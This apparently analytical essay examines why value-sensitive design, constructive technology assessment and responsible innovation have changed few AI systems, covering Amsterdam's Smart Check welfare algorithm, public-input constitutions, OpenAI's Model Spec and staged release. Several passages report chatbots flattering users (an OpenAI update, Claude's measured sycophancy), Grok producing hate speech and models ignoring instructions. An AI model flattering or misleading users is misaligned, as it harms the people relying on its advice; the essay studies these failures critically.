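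Independent researchers have much smaller samples. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the OpenAI study, uses 202,590 conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers caution that their results describe these donors, whose work-related use partly reflects gig work, rather than whole countries. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to chatbots. People who know that researchers will keep their words may avoid certain subjects. The public release of WildChat also omits conversations flagged as toxic, so it would be a poor source for checking OpenAI's account of racist role-play.

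All of these studies observe users, so they miss most indirect stakeholders. OpenAI's study also covers only its consumer plans, which leaves out products that other companies have built on its models.

### Kinds of harm, particular uses and proportions

The forecasters predicted kinds of harm better than particular uses, partly because broad categories are easier to get right. "Spam" covers advertising for anything, and a list of 21 broad risks is likely to include most of what goes wrong. A fair assessment would also count the predicted dangers that never occurred, and would require knowing how likely the forecasters had thought each one. Weidinger and colleagues explicitly left the likelihood of the risks they anticipated to further research.

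A forecast of this sort is still useful to a design team. A team that expects people to confide in a chatbot can start considering what privacy and autonomy require before it knows whether they will talk about divorce or illness. But the team cannot learn from the list whom to interview first. On the 2021 list, exam cheating looks like a minor form of fraud. By late 2025, coursework made up nearly a fifth of conversations on Claude's chat service. Much of that was presumably honest study, but a developer who had known the figure in advance would have had good reason to consult teachers early.

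OpenAI partly failed to foresee the misuse it reported in 2022. The company had prepared for political manipulation but got a good deal of ordinary spam, and it had no earlier service of this kind from which to learn how common each would be.

The 2025 case was mainly a failure to act. OpenAI had misjudged how many people were asking for personal advice, but it did not need that number to test for sycophancy, which its own specification discouraged. In its defence, one warning among dozens is easier to pick out in hindsight, and a company that delayed a release whenever a tester felt uneasy might never release anything. But OpenAI could have written a sycophancy test beforehand, as it began to do within days of withdrawing the update. It would then have had a measurement to support the testers' unease when weighing it against users' approval.

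Anthropic's experience suggests that a test would not have been enough to solve the problem. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for signs of sycophancy, such as giving way when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved. The classifier found them in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 4,600 conversations in the sample were about relationships, so Claude had been too agreeable in more than 1,100 of them, a year after the GPT-4o update had made the danger widely known.

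## Are unknown uses the main obstacle?

Unknown uses are an obstacle, but probably not the main one. VSD, CTA and RRI have changed few AI systems even when the designers knew exactly what the system was for. Incentives, deadlines, secrecy and unequal power seem to explain more of the methods' weak record, although much of the evidence for these factors comes from small interview studies. The two explanations overlap, because a company with no reason to find out whom its model affects will know less about how people use it.

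### Systems with a known use

A team designing narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task such as planning hospital beds, knows roughly who will use it, where and why. If unknown uses were the only obstacle, the methods should have changed many such systems. The reviews of VSD do not show this, and the best case, the Wikipedia recruiting tool, reached level 3. CTA and RRI have done no better with narrow AI.

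The comparison shows that something else holds the methods back, but it doesn't show that unknown uses are no obstacle. If most projects fail for lack of money or authority, few will get far enough for unknown uses to stop them. Also, many of the narrow projects were run by academics who had no product of their own to change, which is a different problem from commercial pressure.

A fairer test would examine a narrow system whose owner wanted to treat people well, had the power to change the design, and let outsiders see the results. Amsterdam had a system that came close to meeting these conditions.

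### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass a suspicious one to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. In more than half of these investigations, they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find serious errors in a larger share of cases. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the algorithm and reported on it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

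The city had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam ran Smart Check as "responsible AI", a loose name for practices such as bias testing, outside advice and public documentation. It did not present the project as VSD, CTA or RRI. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of the system, lists an ethical guide and assessments of privacy and human rights. The work was still close to the three methods, because the city consulted the people affected, chose a definition of fairness and turned it into a number that engineers could test.

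The city's data scientists chose a type of model that people can interpret. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. The model scored each application, and those above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city then had to decide what would count as a fair result. The figures below are for the first version of the model and are rounded from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

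| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on the first two measures. On the third it disadvantaged Dutch people, because flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to have done nothing wrong. The city chose the second measure because it reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so no group should suffer more of them than another. This amounts to a value hierarchy that runs from fairness, to a norm about needless investigations, to a figure that anyone with the data can calculate.

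The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the plan, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to its comments, they reduced the number of variables and dropped age. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that such an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

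That May, the city found that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before bringing in an algorithm, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave applications from people with a non-Western nationality less weight if the application had deserved investigation and more weight if it had not. This nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, shown in the table's last row. It also made the model harder on full-time parents, though nobody had intended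 to affect them.

In internal tests the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 new applications, where an investigation could have real consequences for the applicant. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than the caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was no better at picking the right ones. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

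More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. That would explain part of this failure, and the city could have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam knew what its system was for, but its tests still did not reveal how the system would treat the next group of applicants.

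### Was stopping a success?

There is a good case that it was, because the city set out to learn whether the system worked, measured the results and gave up years of work when they were bad. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, contrasted this with the attitude that a project must succeed "no matter what". Responsiveness in RRI also includes being willing to stop.

But the Participation Council had recommended stopping 20 months earlier, before the city had tested the model on anyone. Elected members of the city council had even less say, since they learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. Groot Wassink later explained the decision to stop by saying that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The Participation Council's objection that the experiment itself affected citizens' fundamental rights had not stopped the project.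 Its members could influence which facts the model used, but they could not decide whether the city should use a model.

Stopping also returned the work to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published their investigation.

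Dropping age from the model is a level 2 result for consultation, because the system never got beyond a pilot. The decision to stop is better evidence for the value of bias testing than of consulting stakeholders, since the city would probably have stopped at about the same time with the tests alone.

Smart Check does not fit either explanation of the methods' weak record well. Its use was known, so unknown uses cannot be to blame. There was also no profit motive and little secrecy. When a reporter requested documents, the city disclosed them immediately and offered an online meeting, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Unequal power did matter, but giving the Participation Council a veto would only have ended the project sooner, not produced a fair algorithm. The task was also difficult, because the training data consisted of officials' past judgements about who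 deserved investigation.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. That project would have had different risks. Participants in a CTA workshop might have raised the idea in time, but only if the city had held the workshop before deciding to look for incorrect applications.

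### Secrecy, investors and politics

Critics of RRI had described some of these difficulties in theory. In *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, Blok and Lemmens (2015) call RRI's demand for transparency naive, because a company profits from knowing things its competitors do not. It can even gain by keeping outsiders ignorant, since people who cannot check its claims about a new product may still support the product. Because investors carry the financial risk, they alone decide whether to go ahead, whatever a workshop has concluded.

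Campaign groups have their own reasons not to help design a product, since they would share the blame if it did harm, and people might accuse them of cooperating with their traditional enemy. Blok and Lemmens also object that writers on RRI assume that innovation is good in itself and that the people discussing it can meet as equals.

Blok and Lemmens also object that nobody can foresee the results of an innovation, however many people take part. Their example is biofuel, which many different groups helped to develop and expected to be cleaner. Farmers then planted more fuel crops, food prices rose, and people in developing countries suffered most. Blok and Lemmens therefore support both explanations, power and unpredictability. Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they themselves complain that research on RRI has concentrated on academic laboratories although most innovation takes place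 in companies.

NanoSoc, a Belgian project that began in 2006 and drew on CTA, brought nanotechnologists from two Flemish research centres together with citizens and interest groups to discuss which developments in nanotechnology were likely and which were desirable. According to van Oudheusden (2014), in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, the organisers assumed that everyone would cooperate, and nobody had planned for conflict. Many participants wanted to influence policy, while the organisers cared more about exploring each other's views. Some of the scientists were very enthusiastic, but the project had "no tangible effect" on strategic decisions at the two centres. The organisers acknowledged this shortcoming, though nobody carried out a formal follow-up study.

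Van Oudheusden argues that supporters of RRI neglect politics. They say little about how participants use power during a discussion, and they seldom admit that preferring discussion to voting or campaigning is itself a political choice. Unlike elected politicians, they also have no mandate to enforce what a discussion concludes. In the NanoSoc case, people outside the laboratories made the larger decisions. The Participation Council in Amsterdam had the same weakness. But nanotechnology had no settled uses at the time, so unknown uses could also explain NanoSoc's failure.

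The founders of VSD regard power as a gap in the method. Jacobs and colleagues quote Friedman and David Hendry, who wrote that how best to account for power relations "remains an open question". Jacobs and colleagues give the example of Apple, which in 2017 stopped iPhone apps from reading the hardware addresses of devices connected to the phone because some apps were using them to work out people's location without permission. The change also broke apps that needed the addresses to offer network services. The developer of one of those apps might have used VSD to find a way of protecting privacy that kept the app useful, but Apple's block ruled that out. Apple's power also let it protect the users of many apps at once, so unequal power does not always work against a value.

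### What practitioners report

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners from commercial AI companies and three outside experts about involving the public in AI development. The interviewees thought that participation could help produce AI that benefits society. But they said that it cost a lot, that people in different parts of a company did it separately, that it could exploit those who took part, and that companies had no incentive to be open about it. They also often lacked a clear context for it, which is close to the problem of unknown uses. Groves and colleagues conclude that participants got no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

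Four of these five barriers are unrelated to unknown uses. This count is only a rough guide, because the interviewees did not measure how much each barrier mattered. The researchers also recruited people partly for their known interest in participatory or responsible AI. The interviewees' colleagues might not have seen any need for participation.

Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) studied specialist ethics staff, whom they called "ethics entrepreneurs". *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) cites that study as evidence that such staff are often only partially connected to their organisation's core decisions. The teams at Microsoft, Google and Meta were in much the same position.

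Do-Ngoc and Carmel studied what happens when people are already committed to a good cause. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who design, assess or govern AI for fighting human trafficking. The participants worked in law enforcement, companies, research or support for survivors. They all wanted to reduce exploitation, but they disagreed about what that required. An investigator who searched the dark web said that victims had "no right to privacy" when their data could help to find them. Someone whose organisation built a support chatbot saw the same data as a danger to the user.

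The chatbot's designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they built it without accounts, did not collect IP addresses, added a button for leaving quickly, and reset each session after two hours of inactivity. Another team left photographs out of a tool for workers, although frontline staff wanted them, because it judged that the photographs could endanger workers. A member of that team credited the "luxury of time" at a research institute. By contrast, a researcher building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour knew that it needed long contact with the people it concerned. The researcher's fellowship provided no money, connections or mandate for this, and the prototype remained unfinished.

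These systems had fairly specific purposes, so the differences between them fit an explanation based on resources and authority better than one based on unknown uses. But the sample is small and varied, and the interviewees were describing their own work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not observe that work or interview any survivors.

One technology developer said that the application of a technology is "always unknown" to its creator, and that questioning the ethics is up to whoever applies it. Developers can cite this uncertainty as a reason not to investigate possible uses. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed similarly passed responsibility along the supply chain. Even the most careful developer will fail to foresee some uses, but developers who have never had the time or authority to investigate cannot know how many are unforeseeable.

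### How defenders of the methods reply

Defenders can accept much of this criticism without giving up the methods. Jacobs and colleagues want designers to analyse power as part of VSD, which can include such an analysis because it does not prescribe particular techniques. Van Oudheusden also wants to improve RRI rather than abandon it, and suggests recording discussions to study who dominates them and letting participants negotiate the rules before they begin. Van Oudheusden adds that RRI has an advantage over earlier forms of technology assessment because European officials support it and it has a place in the European Union's research programmes.

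A defender could also point to the SPICE balloon, where RRI had a clear effect because the funder could hold the trial back. On this view, the poor record elsewhere is the fault of institutions that asked for advice but gave nobody the power to act on it, and it is unfair to blame a design method when a company refuses to use its results. But if that is right, power matters more than the method. A funder could also have delayed SPICE after an ordinary expert review, so a defender would still have to show what RRI added.

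Better procedures would not resolve every disagreement either. De Koning doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, and blamed emotion and the fear of another scandal. The council's members might equally have understood the plan and rejected it. VSD can help designers choose between versions of a product, but it is of limited help when the people affected do not want any version.

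### Telling the two explanations apart

The explanations predict different results in some situations that researchers could study.

| What happens | If unknown uses matter more | If incentives and power matter more |
|---|---|---|
| One company applies the same method to a narrow product and a general-purpose model | The narrow product changes much more | Both change, or neither does, depending on the company's priorities |
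| An ethics team gains the power to delay a general-purpose model | Little changes, because the team still cannot tell what to ask for | The model changes |
| A developer learns much more about how people use its model | More design changes follow | Changes follow mainly where they suit the company |
| A firm builds a single-purpose product on a rented model | The method works about as well as on other narrow AI | Results depend on the firm's deadlines and on what the model's developer lets it alter |

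The third comparison is already possible, because developers can now analyse millions of conversations. When an OpenAI update made its chatbot flatter users, the company had misjudged how people were using ChatGPT, but it already had a rule against flattery. As a first indication, this suggests that the company's priorities were more of an obstacle than its ignorance of uses.

The second comparison would be the most informative, because it changes who has power while leaving the model's uses as uncertain as before. OpenAI has promised to let behavioural problems block a launch. If it published cases where this happened, with the model's behaviour before and after, outsiders could see whether a lack of authority had been the problem. They would also need to know about launches that went ahead despite a warning.

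Public bodies may be the easiest place to begin. Amsterdam could not legally release individual applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them the totals. A company could let researchers examine a product the same way, without handing over users' data.

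## Can the methods be adapted to general-purpose models?

The methods can be adapted to general-purpose models, but each adaptation keeps only part of the original method. Developers have asked the public what general rules a model should follow. Researchers have proposed doing value-sensitive work where companies put a model to use. Some developers release models in stages and correct them when problems appear. Public input on rules has the best evidence, because an experiment compared a model trained on rules drawn from public votes with an otherwise identical one, and Anthropic later added one of those rules to the constitution of a released model. Staged release has also changed systems in use, but the people affected rarely have a say in it. The proposals for value-sensitive work at deployment have not yet changed any system.

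### A constitution from public votes

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a language model. They trained the model with Constitutional AI, a technique in which a model compares possible answers against written principles and learns to prefer those that fit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents the work as research on public participation in AI, so it resembles value-sensitive design but doesn't count as a use of it.

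The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot that included them had produced poor data. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own, and they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution could not satisfy, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

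To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted voters by how similarly they voted, which produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. The researchers kept statements that scored above roughly 0.72, because this gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution.

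*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers the objection. If 95% of the larger group and half of the smaller one support a statement, it has the support of about 79% of all participants but scores only 0.48 and fails. But the scoring protects only groups that vote differently from each other on many statements. Blind people, for example, would have no such protection if they were spread across both groups, though they may know best how a chatbot should serve them.

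The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Few tests of a design method include such a comparison.

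| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues describe this gap as only just statistically significant, and in their abstract they call the two models equivalent on this measure. The public model was also two to three percentage points less representative of American political opinion, from left to right. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion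 more often.

Some differences in behaviour fit the differences between the constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public model was also less biased, and the gap was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

Neither model was a product, so the experiment is a level 2 case, but it gives better evidence of cause than any of the VSD projects. It shows that the wording of a constitution can change a model, but not that the public had to supply the wording, since Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias just as much by writing more about accessibility themselves. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model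 trained this way follows a specific principle.

One principle did reach a product. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic said it had added a principle from this research to Claude's constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights. That meets level 3. It also meets part of level 4, because Anthropic's earlier constitution was public and had no specific focus on accessibility. But Anthropic did not publish a comparison of how Claude 3 treated disabled people with and without the principle, and it might have added a similar one without the research, for example after a complaint. One principle is also a small result from a public constitution that contained 95 ideas.

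In *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains its reasoning and asks the model to use judgement, instead of listing separate principles as it had before. This may help the model in situations that no list covers. But it also makes a public vote harder to use, because people can agree or disagree with one sentence much more easily than with several pages of argument.

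The experiment included a simple version of VSD's empirical investigation but little of the conceptual one. Participants voted on each statement separately, without discussing what a word such as "unbiased" should mean. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs will need much more human input.

### What OpenAI accepted and refused

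By February 2025, OpenAI had begun pilot studies of about 1,000 people, and it said that month that it wanted to consider much broader public input in future. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the survey that followed, of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of them were in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 of these prompts and explained the ranking.

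OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to its model specification, the Model Spec, and compared the results with the participants' rankings, so participants did not have to read the Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may exaggerate how well the Spec matched public opinion. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings could have matched participants' rankings for reasons unrelated to the Spec. The figure also depends on which prompts OpenAI chose.

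OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher picked up subtleties that the automated process missed, such as participants' wish for models to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read a million people's answers this way.

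OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It was less willing to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec, and it did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, describes one accepted change. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content, and the new wording made clear that this included material for a broad audience about specific politicians, parties or campaigns. OpenAI rejected a proposal to allow political messages tailored to specific people or groups, because someone could use them for large-scale manipulation. It postponed another proposal, to allow erotica for consenting adults, until it had better safeguards.

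OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the September 2025 version of the Spec included improvements based on this public input. That is a level 2 result, comparable to a research group revising its plans. It would reach level 3 if OpenAI published a released model's answers from before and after the wording changed, and the answers differed.

A critic could call the consultation cosmetic, because OpenAI chose the questions and judged the proposals. The accepted change in OwnYourAI's summary clarified an existing rule. OpenAI did not adopt the two proposals that would have allowed more, although many participants supported them. This fits the complaint by Groves and colleagues that companies invite participation without giving up power over decisions.

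OpenAI has a reasonable answer in the case of political messages. Participants judged one conversation at a time and had no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to every voter. Those voters would be indirect stakeholders, and a VSD team would have to consider them even if every user wanted the feature. But an outsider reviewing the proposals could have made the same argument, and participants might have trusted the refusal more if it hadn't come from OpenAI.

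### The Model Spec as a value hierarchy

Value-sensitive work on a specification can involve consulting the public or examining how the document connects values to behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a structure much like Van de Poel's value hierarchy, with broad aims at the top, then rules, and then examples of answers that follow or break them. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users or companies building on the model can change.

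OpenAI, for example, values intellectual freedom, and from this it derives a norm that the model should assume good intentions and avoid moralising. Under this norm, a model asked for a business plan for a tobacco company should write it without first asking the user to justify starting such a business. Anyone can check whether it does by typing in the request, and nobody needs to have predicted that a tobacco entrepreneur would use the model.

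The example also shows that the hierarchy can miss indirect stakeholders. The user gets a helpful answer, but the future smokers have no part in the conversation. OpenAI chose to favour the user's freedom here, and a VSD team that had interviewed people with lung disease might have chosen differently.

In March 2026 OpenAI also published tests of how well its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes these tests, which use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI had no such test for flattery before the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI admits that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec, teach something unintended or fail to cover an unusual situation.

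OpenAI reorganised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models must understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. This means models should consider indirect stakeholders, but it doesn't involve those people in writing the Spec.

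Under the new version, models should also use context, including earlier conversations, to work out what people want. In VSD, a design team decides what privacy means for job applicants before it writes a requirement. Here the model has to make more of that judgement during the conversation. This reduces the problem of unknown uses, since the model can respond to a setting that OpenAI never imagined. But the applicant still has no say, and nobody reviews the model's interpretation before it takes effect.

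The critic Zvi Mowshowitz called the old Spec solid and found the new one much like it in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are no help with difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in a value hierarchy, because designers need the middle level most when two values conflict. Neither the model nor an engineer writing a test can learn which value should take priority from an example in which the values agree.

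The Spec mixes public values with the company's own. One of the opening goals in OpenAI (2025), the October version, is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI deserves credit for stating this openly, as designers are meant to do in VSD. OpenAI adds that these goals are not direct instructions to the model, but they help determine how the model should interpret an ambiguous rule. The company's interest in avoiding embarrassment could therefore affect an answer about someone else's problem.

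Working on general rules also sacrifices some precision. *C3AI* cites research by Kundu and colleagues in which a few broad principles about the good of humanity were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, while more specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. A developer can probably settle much of a model's manner without knowing its uses, but it cannot decide how long a screening company should keep an application. The second adaptation leaves such questions to people closer to the use.

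### Participation in layers

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Harini Suresh and colleagues argue that the public cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for every purpose, because participation depends on a context that such a model lacks. They therefore divide the work into three layers. The foundation is the general-purpose model, and the surface is a particular application. The subfloor is the layer between them, where people in one field, such as health care or journalism, develop shared data, technical tools, norms and rules.

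For the medication reminder, the father and daughter would take part at the surface, where a small firm decides who hears about a missed tablet. Patients' associations, pharmacists and hospitals would work at the subfloor. They might agree on how any assistant should respond when someone may have taken a double dose, and write tests that every firm in the field could use. The model's developer would remain responsible for matters common to all uses, such as whether the model can recite private addresses.

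The middle layer saves each firm from repeating the same interviews, which would reduce the huge number of studies a developer would otherwise need. It may also give people some influence over the developer. A firm with 200 customers is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to change its training, but an association of hospitals might, especially if it had test results showing a dangerous answer about heart medicines.

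Suresh and colleagues illustrate the scheme with cases from clinical care, financial services and journalism. It is still a proposal, so it is at level 1. Parts of a middle layer are starting to appear, but without the participation the scheme calls for. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced versions of its models for health care that can search a special index of medical evidence and cite what they find (Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*). Many health products could share such an index. To match the scheme, patients and clinicians would need a say in which evidence the index contains and what the model does when studies disagree.

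Designing an application on top of a general-purpose model preserves more of VSD than a public vote does, because the designers know how the application will be used and can meet the people it affects. But they don't control the whole product. Interviews might show that the model's answers about medicines sound too certain. The firm can add an instruction or a warning, but if the instruction fails, the firm cannot retrain a model it only rents.

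### Asking users about system prompts

The instruction it would add is part of the system prompt, the directions a company gives a model before any user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) applies VSD values directly to these prompts. The researchers first collected 1,309 of them, some published by AI companies and others leaked or shared online, and sorted their contents into seven topics, such as the model's role, communication style and safety. Most of the prompts configured a model for a single purpose, such as teaching German to beginners, so the people who wrote them did know what the product was for.

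Then 109 users rated the importance of thirteen values from the VSD literature. Almost 80% rated privacy as extremely important, and its average rating was 4.7 out of 5. Freedom from bias and human welfare came next. The lowest average was 3.3, which still counts as moderately important. Such ratings give designers little help when values conflict, because people can call everything important without deciding what they would give up.

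Participants' choices for particular topics are more useful. Each participant could select up to five values for each of three topics. More than 80% chose freedom from bias for prompts about the quality of answers. For prompts about the model's style, many chose calmness and courtesy, which they seldom chose elsewhere. Participants also worried that companies would introduce bias while trying to remove it. One pointed out that people in a few cities write the prompts, and that their values may differ from those of the products' users.

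About 89% of participants wanted to be able to see at least part of a system prompt, at least in some situations, and 79% wanted some influence over it. Only 8% wanted to edit it freely. Most of the others who wanted influence preferred limited options, such as setting preferences or choosing from a list, and some feared that they would make the answers worse or disable a safeguard.

The researchers kept two of VSD's three investigations, examining existing technology and asking users what they value. But they gave participants a ready-made list of values with short descriptions and interviewed no indirect stakeholders, such as job applicants whose applications the model reads. They recommend changes to prompts but don't report that any company made them, so the study is at level 1.

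Unlike most of the technology that Collingridge worried about, system prompts remain easy to change after their effects are known. A company can rewrite one in minutes without retraining the model. In July 2025, after its chatbot Grok produced hate speech, xAI changed the chatbot's prompt several times within a week, adding and removing instructions about political views. But a company can remove a protective instruction just as quickly, and users usually cannot see that it has been removed.

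Neumann and colleagues cite research showing that models do not always follow their prompts, particularly in long conversations or when the instructions are complicated. Training can also leave a model with tendencies that a prompt cannot override. Even a firm that carefully applies value-sensitive design to its prompt therefore needs to test whether the model behaves as intended.

### Release as an experiment

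The third adaptation is based on the assumption that some effects will appear only in use. Van de Poel argued in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) that nobody can predict all the social effects of a new technology, so introducing it is in practice an experiment on society, and the people responsible should treat it as one. He based his conditions for an acceptable experiment on the ethics of medical research: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be fair.

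Several of his conditions would suit a general-purpose model. Developers should learn what they can by safer means first, contain the risks, expand gradually, monitor what happens, and be able and willing to stop. Other conditions concern the people in the experiment, who should know about it, have some influence over how it is run and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should have extra protection. These conditions are more demanding than Umbrello and van de Poel's later advice to release AI in small steps, because they also cover whether people agreed to take part.

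OpenAI has adopted something close to the first group of conditions. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, it said that a model must now pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. The reviews resemble the stage gate that delayed the SPICE balloon, except that an outside funder controlled that gate and OpenAI controls its own. The review requirement changes OpenAI's procedures, and it would also count as an influence on models if OpenAI showed that a review had led staff to alter one or hold it back.

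Use by staff is a sensible intermediate step. Employees can discover that a model deletes files or ignores instructions, but they are less likely to find out how it treats a lonely teenager or an applicant whose CV is in poor English.

Monitoring after release has already changed products. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automatic monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI had meant only to improve the length of the model's answers. Its explanation is specific and plausible, though outsiders cannot check it. This is a level 3 case for monitoring as a company practice, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the practice to VSD, CTA or RRI.

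Experience may also shape the written rules. OpenAI revised its Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. In October 2025, six months after the flattering update, it added a section on respecting people's ties to the real world, which discourages the model from promoting isolation or emotional reliance. Researchers at DeepMind had described that danger in 2021. The order of events suggests that OpenAI acted because of experience rather than the earlier forecast, although timing alone is weak evidence. OpenAI is still trying to reduce flattery. On the day of its 2026 revision of the Spec, it announced an update to make GPT-6 less flattering for users of its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot.

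However, monitoring finds harm only after someone has suffered it. Gradual release reduces this problem without removing it. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault does harm in one conversation in a million, and the developer's monitoring detects one harmful conversation in ten. On average, the fault will harm ten people before the developer notices it, whether the release is large or small. The developer would notice it after about ten days in a trial with a million conversations a day, and after a few hours in a full release with 100 million a day.

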